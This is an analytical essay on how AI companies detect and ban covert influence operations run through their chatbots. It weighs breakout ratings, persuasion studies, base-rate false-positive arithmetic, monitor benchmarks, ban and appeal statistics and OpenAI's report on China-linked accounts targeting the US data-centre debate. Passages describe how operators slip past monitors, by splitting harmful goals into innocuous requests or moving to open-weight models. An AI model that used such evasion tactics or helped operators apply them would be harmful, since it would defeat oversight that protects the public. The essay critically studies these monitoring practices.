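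The ratings are not entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definitions place an operation that appears on several platforms but doesn't spread further in Category 2. The UAE rating also seems to rest mainly on the number of platforms. The table may therefore overstate how far some of these operations spread.

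More importantly, the scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Nimmo based it on spread because researchers can observe spread but usually don't know what an operation was trying to achieve. His example is two opposing rallies that Russian trolls secretly organised in Houston in 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The trolls may have been pleased to get anyone onto the street, or disappointed that there was no fight.

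*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek a mass audience but misses those that don't need one. The MEK-linked chats are an example of the latter. Their Category 2 rating sounds mild, but it doesn't measure what might happen to somebody in Iran who confided in someone posing as a friend.

Still, Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no engagement from real people, and the widest reach came through state media. The Central African operation had an FM radio station, and RT broadcast at least some of the material written with Claude. Those outlets already had audiences and would have kept them after an account ban.

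### Would the operations have failed anyway?

Monitoring may not be the reason the audiences were small. Anthropic's best argument is that if it notices a campaign "while the operation is still being built", it can ban the operators before they find an audience.

There is some evidence for this. The Malaysian operation registered its fake news site in May 2026, and Anthropic removed it by August at the latest. The LKM case is less convincing. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience, but the sites were publishing by September 2025 and the report covers only bans from December onwards. The network therefore had at least two and a half months, and published nearly 9,000 articles, without attracting many readers, so it may just have been bad at finding them.

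Many influence operations were failing before AI companies monitored anything. In 2020, Nimmo described a Chinese network called Spamouflage, which had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. All the reactions to its posts came from other accounts in the network. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so monitoring by AI companies can't explain that failure. OpenAI found links between Spamouflage and the user behind the Takaichi reports, whose campaign also reached almost nobody. By the user's own count, social media platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which may explain its failure better than anything OpenAI did.

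To measure the effect of monitoring, we need to know what would have happened without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence operations themselves can likewise be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what it would probably have been without them. Neither company has published such a comparison for its bans. A useful one might compare similar operations that the company caught at different stages, although there may be too few of them to learn much.

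The threat reports include only operations that somebody detected, and clumsy ones are probably easier to detect. A skilled operation might have reached millions of people without appearing in the table. So the low ratings don't show that covert influence is harmless or that monitoring keeps it in check.

Another objection is that a banned operator can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers without an AI company seeing the prompts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, confirmed in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some have done so. But people don't always use the most private tool they have. The Chinese user brought his reports to ChatGPT even though they described teams that already ran local models. A company that has identified an operation can also share what it learned with social networks, which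 can remove the accounts regardless of which model wrote the posts.

### Fewer people are looking

The companies' reports matter more if nobody else does the same work, and the US government now does less of it. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. It had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to extend its mandate. According to the security association ASIS, the Justice Department also shut the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.

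Democrats objected that closing the State Department office left Russia and China unopposed. The office's critics saw it as a threat to free speech. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), the committee's chairman accused the office of using taxpayers' money to silence Americans. People who agree may not be reassured if private companies take over part of its work, although companies can't imprison the users they ban.

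The companies also have less democratic oversight than a government office. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the computer scientist John Thickstun said it was uncomfortable for AI companies to make "value judgments at societal scale" without such oversight. He was talking about unsafe uses of AI in general, but political speech seems like an especially hard case.

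### Could AI make these operations more persuasive?

If AI makes propaganda more effective, past failures may be a poor guide to the future. The best recent evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of its experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

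The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It shifted opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

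The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

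This is worrying, but it doesn't transfer easily to the operations in the threat reports. Most of them published articles or short comments, so they couldn't respond to a reader's doubts, and a comment has no room for dozens of claims. The participants had also agreed to a paid study, where the median persuasive conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes, while a troll on X has to find someone willing to talk for that long.

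The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election, but only if an operation held long conversations with a large share of voters, which none of the published cases came close to doing.

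I think the results most strongly support catching operations that talk to people privately, as the MEK-linked users and the Chinese recruiter did. These conversations are the closest to what the researchers tested, and few outsiders can see them. The AI company may see both sides if the operator pastes in the replies. But then its staff may read messages from the person being deceived, who never agreed to share them with an AI company and may not know one is involved.

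## How many innocent users would be flagged?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how often their software wrongly flags political writing, so outsiders can't directly count the innocent users who are flagged. That number depends mainly on how many people the software examines and how often it is wrong about the innocent ones. The rarity of covert operators instead affects how likely a flagged user is to be guilty.

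### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 60 million people ask a chatbot for political text over a year, and 6,000 of them work for covert influence operations, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. A classifier catches 90% of the operators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The classifier flags 5,400 operators and misses 600. It also flags 1% of the other 59,994,000 users, or about 600,000 innocent people. Under 1% of the users it flags are operators.

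Many people are surprised that a test that wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious computer commands, illustrates this with a medical example from the researcher Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. Even if the test never misses a case, about 99% of the people who test positive are healthy. The paper's own model also produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They advised accepting the false alarms and having analysts sift through them rather than missing real attacks. That is sensible advice for computer commands, but having analysts read people's political drafts would itself intrude on their privacy.

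Before any check, the odds that a given user is an operator are 1 to 9,999. The classifier flags 90% of operators and 1% of innocent users, so a flag multiplies those odds by 90. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 111.

If everyone flagged goes through a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, the odds rise by another factor of 90. The second check leaves 4,860 operators and about 6,000 innocent users, so 45% of those still flagged are operators. A third independent check would leave 4,374 operators and about 60 innocent users. The company would then almost always be right about the people it accused, but it would have missed more than a quarter of the operators.

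To achieve this accuracy, the company has to examine the conversations of about 605,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, in the second check. If staff did this and spent ten minutes on each user, they would need about 100,000 hours, a year's work for more than 50 people. Software could do the second check instead, leaving staff to read the conversations of only about 10,900 users. But the software would need more information than the original request, such as the user's history. The users it cleared might still be affected, since Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years.

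The table changes one assumption at a time. Any second check has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes.

| Assumption changed | Innocent users flagged at first | Operators' share after one check | Operators' share after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 60,000 operators (1 in 1,000) | 599,000 | 8.3% | 89% |
| 600 operators (1 in 100,000) | 600,000 | 0.09% | 7.5% |
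| 0.1% of innocent users flagged | 60,000 | 8.3% | 99% |
| 10% of innocent users flagged | 6 million | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| 50% of operators caught | 600,000 | 0.5% | 20% |

The number of innocent users flagged hardly changes with the number of operators. In a year with almost no covert operations, the classifier would still flag about as many innocent people, and reviewers would find very few operators in the chats they read. Reducing the false-positive rate makes much more difference to innocent users than catching a larger share of operators.

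The example also counts each user once, but software may score each conversation. If every political chat independently had a 1% chance of a false flag, someone with 30 such chats would have a 26% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. People who write about politics most often, such as campaign volunteers or the retired man who wants thirty comments a week, would be the most likely to be falsely flagged.

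### Why a second check may repeat the first one's mistakes

It is generous to assume that the two checks make independent errors. Suppose the classifier flags an exile because she uses a VPN and writes under a false name. A reviewer who opens her account will see the same evidence. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the innocent users it received, instead of 1%, about 120,000 of them would remain under suspicion, along with the 4,860 operators. Only 4% of the remaining suspects would be guilty.

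Checks by related AI models might be especially prone to this. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company's classifiers are Claude models, either prompted or specially trained for the task. If another Claude model then summarised the account for a reviewer, it might misread the same joke or awkward English.

Human reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked an early version of ChatGPT to rate how suspicious various statements were. He concluded that such models were likely to mistake fiction, sarcasm and exaggeration for threats, and that people might trust a warning more because it came from a sophisticated system. His test was small, and newer models are probably better at recognising jokes. But he also described a 2012 case that involved no AI, in which Homeland Security officers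 detained a British tourist and his friend on arrival in Los Angeles. The tourist had used "destroy" in a tweet as slang for partying, and had joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe. The officers searched the pair's suitcases for shovels, and they still took the tweet literally after he explained what he meant.

A second check is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses different evidence. For example, a reviewer who found the exile's finished article on her own openly run website would learn something they could not learn by rereading her prompts.

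### What tests of monitors have found

Researchers have tested AI monitors mostly on hacking, fraud and other misuse, so the results only roughly indicate how well monitors would handle political writing. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, one of the closest tests to an AI company's situation. In some, a user split a harmful goal into requests that each looked innocent, much as an influence operation might order one harmless comment at a time. In others, the harmful instruction came from outside, for instance in an email the agent read.

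The researchers ran 17 versions of a monitor and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. On the split-up requests, most versions caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful transcripts. The worked example has a similar catch rate, 90%, but a false positive rate one-tenth as large. At a 10% rate, a monitor would flag 6 million out of 60 million innocent users. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% to compare monitors, not to estimate what any company tolerates.

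Pramod and colleagues also made copies of harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refused to help. Monitors on most of the models they tried still flagged 28–48% of the copies in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, and they describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". For influence operations, though, a refused request can be a valuable lead. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the user turned out to be linked to Chinese law enforcement. Whether flagging a refused request is a mistake depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch harmful replies or harmful users.

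A single accuracy score can also hide a large difference in false positives. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on finding disloyal employees in a simulated company. Two models scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines how many culprits a system finds with how many of its accusations are right. But their false alarm rates during ordinary activity, measured separately, were 2.1% and 81.3%. The first model passed three people on for investigation, and the second passed on 41. *OrgForge-IT* calls a model that gets its accuracy by reviewing every employee "a review system" rather than a detection system. If an AI company published only an F1 score for its political classifier, readers couldn't tell how often it flagged innocent users.

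Other tests suggest what causes false flags. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models explained real computer attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity. They seemed to overreact to unusual names and large amounts of activity. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested ways of finding business accounts that criminals had taken over. An AI agent wrongly flagged 138 accounts, 109 of which belonged to legitimate businesses that had changed their content, language or the country they were advertising in.

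Adding a stage that drew on further knowledge cut the false alarms from 138 to 41, but the resulting system missed 17 of the 50 real takeovers. A simpler statistical method produced only 20 false alarms but missed 31 takeovers. An AI company faces the same trade-off when it sets the score that triggers a flag. If it has few reviewers, it will probably choose a high threshold, which flags fewer innocent users but misses more operators.

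### Whose precautions look suspicious?

Innocent users are unlikely to be flagged at equal rates. Exiles, activists, organisers and people writing in a second language can resemble operators. An exile may hide her location to protect her relatives from the police at home, and an activist may use a pseudonym to keep her job or stay out of prison. An operator may use the same methods to conceal which country he works for, or to make one speaker look like several. A reviewer who sees only a VPN or a single false name can't tell which purpose it serves.

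*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reported that its system for detecting automated Twitter accounts wrongly classified 15% of the humans in one dataset as bots. The system tended to give high bot scores to people who tweeted in several languages, and it also misclassified some unusually active users and some organisations.

Organisers have a further problem, because coordination is often honest. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists can coordinate authentically, and that someone can run a single fake account without coordinating with anyone. According to its survey of the research, methods for detecting coordination have worked well, but attempts to separate honest from deceptive coordination have had only limited success.

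An average false-positive rate can hide all of this. Suppose that 200,000 of the 60 million users in the worked example are dissidents or exiles who take such precautions, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of them, or 40,000 people. The 200,000 would make up 0.3% of users but account for nearly 7% of the false flags, and the company could still truthfully report that it wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent users.

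### How bot detectors found bots that weren't there

Social media research is a warning against trusting flags that nobody has checked. Many studies of political manipulation on Twitter relied on Botometer, a tool that scores how much an account resembles a bot. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) examined whether the accounts Botometer flagged were really bots.

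In April 2018, with the usual threshold, Botometer classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added the politicians to its training data. But in May 2019, Botometer still misclassified 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 21.9% of staff at UN Women. It also missed many real bots, including 36% of those on a list compiled by *New Scientist*.

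Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study of Twitter accounts that followed German political parties. The original researchers had estimated that 9.9% of followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%, or about 270,000 accounts. They examined 109 of these accounts by hand, ranging from the highest scores to the lowest that still counted as a bot. In this and their other checks, which covered hundreds of flagged accounts, they found no malicious bots posing as people. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people.

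They also pointed out that the reasoning was circular, because choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing roughly how common bots are, which is what the studies were trying to find out. A researcher who expected many bots could choose a low threshold and so count many accounts as bots. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took many flags as evidence of many operations.

Twitter's own systems made mistakes too. Days before the 30th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre in 2019, the company suspended accounts that had criticised the Chinese government. Reuters' *Twitter apologises for blocked China accounts ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* (2019) quotes Twitter as saying that this was routine action against platform manipulation, which can "catch false positives", and that the Chinese authorities hadn't mass-reported the accounts. The Next Web's *Twitter accidentally blocked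 accounts of China dissidents ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* reported that hundreds of accounts were suspended.

The scale of the enforcement makes this explanation plausible. In B&T's *Twitter Slammed For Removing Anti-China Accounts On Eve Of Tiananmen Square Anniversary*, Twitter said it challenged 8–10 million accounts a week. If one in 10,000 of those challenges were mistaken, it would wrongly challenge 800 to 1,000 people every week. Losing an account just before the anniversary harms a dissident about as much whether or not Twitter targeted her for her opinions.

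### What Anthropic's ban figures can and can't tell us

The table combines the figures for bans, appeals and reversals in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with the company's later figures. The percentages are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
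| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully as bans increased, become more generous with appeals, or made one large mistake that it then corrected. The published totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

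These figures also don't show how often Anthropic wrongly bans people for political writing. The total covers bans of every kind, and influence operations are probably a tiny fraction of it, so Anthropic could be wrong about half of its political bans without visibly changing the table. The definition of the total may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans only as a response to violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

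The biggest gap in the data is the 96.5% of bans in early 2026 that weren't appealed. Many of these accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones, but others may have belonged to innocent people who gave up or didn't expect a fair hearing. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* tells users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. A dissident in such a location who was wrongly banned for running an influence operation might therefore be unable to appeal without drawing attention to where she had opened her account.

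The 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed are 0.4% of all bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true figure is probably lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but even this is a guess, because a rejected appeal doesn't prove guilt. None of these numbers is a false-positive rate as defined in the worked example, because calculating one requires knowing how many innocent users the software examined.

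For comparison, online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Anthropic reverses a smaller share, which could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or admits fewer. Many of the platforms' decisions were also about individual posts, so users could often see what they were disputing.

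### Does it help to look at behaviour instead of opinions?

AI companies can reply that they look for clusters of accounts that behave like an operation, whatever opinions the accounts express, rather than banning people as covert operators because a classifier flagged one request, as in the worked example. Anthropic, for example, used Clio, a tool for analysing large numbers of conversations, to find patterns of misuse before it banned the influence-for-hire service in 2025.

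This is a good reply, partly because it changes the base rate. Suppose investigators already know of one operator and find 20 accounts that share his payment card, half of which belong to his operation. Each account then has even odds of belonging to it, and a flag from the same imperfect classifier would raise those odds to 90 to 1. Outside tips help in the same way, and at least three of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report were found through tips or existing investigations. The reply is weaker when investigators look for a first lead by using software to scan everyone.

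There is also good evidence that behaviour can reveal more than text. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm. They trained some classifiers on what users wrote and others on what users did, such as starting a thread or replying to someone. The best behavioural classifier scored 94.9% on a version of F1 that gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight, against 91.2% for text. When the classifiers had only a user's first three actions, the gap widened to 91.4% against 74.2%. Trolls tended to start several threads in quick succession, while newcomers usually began by replying to others.

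These results may not carry over to chatbots. About 1 in 120 users in the study was a troll, a far higher base rate than in the worked example, and Reddit had already caught all of these trolls. Single habits were also weak evidence. Trolls posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, but ordinary users did so 12.8% of the time, so a quick second post would only about double the odds that a user was a troll. Schneider and colleagues also found a group of 18 trolls who behaved much more like ordinary users than the other trolls did. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) found only small differences between operators and ordinary users on some measures, in campaigns targeting Venezuela and Uganda, and suggests that such accounts are harder to detect when real people run them.

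Even when a company correctly identifies deceptive accounts, removing them can harm people who weren't part of the deception. In July 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning that they worked together to mislead people about who ran them (Facebook, 2018). One of the pages, Resisters, had created an event for a protest against a far-right rally in Washington. Facebook disabled the event too. About 2,600 users had shown interest and more than 600 had said they would attend.

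Facebook avoided judging anyone's opinions. It said it shouldn't comment on the political motives of states, and it didn't name a culprit. Its evidence was suggestive. The people behind the pages had used VPNs and internet phone services, and a known Internet Research Agency account had once helped run Resisters for about seven minutes. In Facebook's *July 31 press call transcript* (2018), its security chief called that link "interesting but not determinative". DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, an analysis by researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also cited non-native phrases in the page's posts. The analysis raised no suspicions about the event's other hosts.

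Facebook acknowledged that administrators of five legitimate pages had co-hosted the event. HuffPost reported that a coalition of local groups had taken over the planning, and that activists commonly use VPNs because white supremacists publish their personal details. Brendan Orsinger, a Washington organiser who had helped run Resisters, came to think one of his contacts there might have been fake, but said many of the others were genuine activists.

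Facebook may therefore have been wrong to remove the event even if it was right about Resisters. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, objected that the real organisers had no chance to explain themselves first. It compared the case with "We Are All Khaled Said", an Egyptian protest page that Facebook took down in 2010 because its administrator used a false name. Facebook restored that page once another administrator stepped in, a few months before the page was used to call for the protests of 25 January 2011.

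In Washington, Facebook offered to help promote a replacement event, and more than 1,500 people soon signed up as attending or interested. But one organiser said in Colorlines' *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page* that the removal had cut them off from the people they had already reached. Other organisers told HuffPost they were spending the days before the rally answering reporters who asked whether they were Russian.

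## Who decides that a political debate is being manipulated?

Facebook had no obvious business interest in whether the Washington rally went ahead, but OpenAI had one in the subject of its June 2026 threat report. The company needs data centres, and the report covered Chinese users who had attacked them, as well as users linked to attacks on OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, the deception was real and hardly anyone saw it. But the report came out when investors and politicians were already accusing opponents of data centres of working for China.

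### What OpenAI found

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company had banned. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but their working documents were more revealing.

A group that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon" asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts and avoiding detection. OpenAI concluded that the group was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It didn't name the company or claim that Beijing had ordered the work.

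These users wanted short English comments and comic strips arguing that data centres were raising household electricity bills. For some of the comics they used a legitimate regional newspaper's coverage of a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays in advance for power plants to be available when demand peaks. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X, next to links to genuine news stories.

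The claims about prices had some basis. TechSpot pointed out that Bloomberg had found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres, though that doesn't prove that data centres caused the whole increase or that household bills rose by as much. Plenty of Americans sincerely made the same argument, and OpenAI's objection was to the use of fake American personas to make it.

The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for cartoons and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users wanted the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user described their own accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group also asked for risk assessments of protests and petitions, in language typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI couldn't establish who employed the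 users. They also requested antisemitic comments and harassment of dissidents.

OpenAI linked this group to accounts on X that claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised, an allegation it called "entirely false". None of those accounts seemed to have posted anything written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI based the link on their public behavior. They repeatedly interacted with the tariff accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

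OpenAI put the tariff operation in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. It published no rating for the data centre campaign, although CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported ratings of 1 and 2. OpenAI found no meaningful spread in either case. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the Chinese operation had succeeded. He also said that many people on both sides held reasonable and sincere views.

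### What other people made of it

Accusations against opponents of data centres began before the report. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed some of the opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money", and the fund manager Gavin Baker speculated about a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. Industry groups made similar claims in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, but admitted they couldn't say precisely how many posts came from China. One of their examples, from an account based in Africa, repeated complaints about a data centre in Georgia that the *New York Times* had covered.

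Some headlines then went well beyond OpenAI's findings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) was more careful in its opening lines, which said only that the accounts had "sought to" stir up opposition. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* credited the accounts with an effect that OpenAI said it hadn't found.

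The same thing happened in August, when X reported that about 200 (0.1%) of some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. Axios covered the report in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), which further down described domestic opposition as "very real" and noted that X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that rely on data centres.

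Researchers who track influence operations were more doubtful. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR, "We haven't found much," referring to evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign against data centres. He didn't dispute that OpenAI had found some Chinese accounts. He couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but thought it had no need to. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Dina Sadek of the analytics company Graphika said domestic actors were leading the online opposition. Her company had found no organised foreign campaigns, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that sometimes mentioned US technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

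Some people in Washington still blamed foreign influence despite these doubts. According to Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”*, House Speaker Mike Johnson called opposition to data centers a "Chinese psyop" in the autumn and said he really believed it. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reported that two committee chairmen wanted the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate nonprofit groups, and cited OpenAI's report as part of a "foreign-influence trail". It added that OpenAI hadn't called ordinary opposition foreign-directed.

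OpenAI isn't responsible for most of this. House Republicans had asked the FBI for a briefing a week before OpenAI's report came out. On the day it appeared, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, but his letter doesn't mention OpenAI. The politicians relied much more on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency think tank that had alleged a foreign campaign in May. Even its head of research, Sam Lyman, told a House hearing that Americans also had genuine concerns, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*.

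Chinese state media misread the findings in the other direction. In Global Times' *OpenAI's China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence, reflects US anxiety*, an industry analyst argued that the accusation was baseless because the operation had failed to spread, but an operation can exist even if it fails. The newspaper also quoted Linvill's remark, which was about a different question.

### Can a company investigate speech about itself?

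There is some evidence that OpenAI's investigators were fair. OpenAI reported that the operation had failed and called the debate legitimate, which a company that only wanted to discredit its critics would have had little reason to do. CyberScoop observed that OpenAI was "not a neutral party", but also that the company hadn't claimed foreign propaganda was driving the opposition.

Other parts of the report read more like advocacy. OpenAI described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" without stating that it needs data centres itself. It rejected the false claim about its own security but didn't say whether the claim about electricity prices was true. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the findings a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local resistance.

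OpenAI's explanation of the motive is also less certain than its evidence of deception. It compared the attacks on its reputation with a 2022 Chinese campaign against foreign rare earth companies, and noted that the attacks followed a Communist Party meeting that had made AI a priority. That is suggestive, but the same weeks brought a new American tariff threat and plenty of other reasons to post about technology. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley cites Linvill's point that a government serious about influencing this debate probably wouldn't use OpenAI's own product. OpenAI called the choice ironic and said it couldn't explain it. Still, operators are sometimes careless, as the police-linked user was when he brought his reports to ChatGPT.

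A conflict of interest can also affect which cases a company looks for and publishes. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI searches as hard for a lobbying firm that invents residents to praise a new data centre as it does for other manipulation, or whether it would publish a case that embarrassed a business partner. Even if every report is honest, the selection of cases could give the public a slanted picture.

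Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's investigation. They can examine the posts in its screenshots, compare dates and see which accounts shared them, although this gets harder once X suspends the accounts. They can't read the prompts, the work reports or the connection records, which are the main evidence that the data centre group worked for a Chinese company. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI most on who was responsible, the finding that mattered most politically.

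### Who comes under suspicion?

An accusation can hurt people even without evidence. In May, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a vast data centre planned for Utah, claimed to have found two Chinese "cells" in the state. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit that he said had received millions of dollars from China. NPR checked its tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years. The other was Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates and had posted about the project. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner, said the firm was "certainly not a Chinese cell".

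On 25 June, O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the individuals he had named. Most of those he had accused sued him for defamation. OpenAI's report came after his claims, so it didn't cause them, but a true report about a few fake accounts can make the next such claim sound more plausible. Richards (2026) argues in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once somebody has tied it to foreign influence.

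The suspicion doesn't seem to have reduced opposition to data centres. In University of Pennsylvania surveys reported by Axios, the share of Americans opposed to new ones in their area rose 12 percentage points between early spring and August, to 61%. The greater risk may be that officials take opponents less seriously. A planning officer who has just read about foreign trolls posing as farmers and teachers may distrust the ten comments about the dam even when ten real neighbours wrote them. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

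### Where does political consultancy end?

One of the Chinese work reports described combining Facebook advertisements with ordinary posts and testing different topics and formats on different audiences. Any marketing agency might write the same thing. The report was a plan for a covert operation because it also included invented people and plans to evade detection.

The table compares how openly several participants in the data centre debate, foreign and domestic, presented themselves.

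| Who was speaking | How they presented themselves | Who paid, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| The "Data Center Bandwagon" users | As invented Americans | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments |
| Elevate Strategies | Under its own name | Nobody paid for the posts, according to Finlayson |
| Party for Socialism and Liberation | Under its own logo | Unknown; the party doesn't disclose its donors |
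| Facebook pages run from Bangladesh | As local pages, such as "Indiana Life" | Possibly nobody; the pages may earn money from attention |
| Influencers who made videos about the Chinese technological threat | As individual commentators | A group backed by technology figures |

*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) mentions a WIRED investigation that reported on the influencers. If they hid the payments and used Claude to write their scripts, they would have broken Anthropic's rule against concealed sponsorship.

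The Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party, is harder to classify. Some of its leaders also help lead nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai whose network often repeats the Chinese government's positions. According to RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026), Taylor Frazier McCollum's petition against a data centre near her home had 180 signatures before the party promoted it and later passed 20,000. McCollum said she had received no money from outside groups connected to China.

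The party campaigned openly, and protesters carried signs with its logo. Masley considers Maryland the clearest case of the party making a difference, but points out that nobody has shown that Singham funds the party. Even if he does, McCollum was a real resident with her own reasons to object, and most of the people who signed presumably were too. Popular Information calculated that the party had been active in only 11 of the more than 500 places that had restricted data centres.

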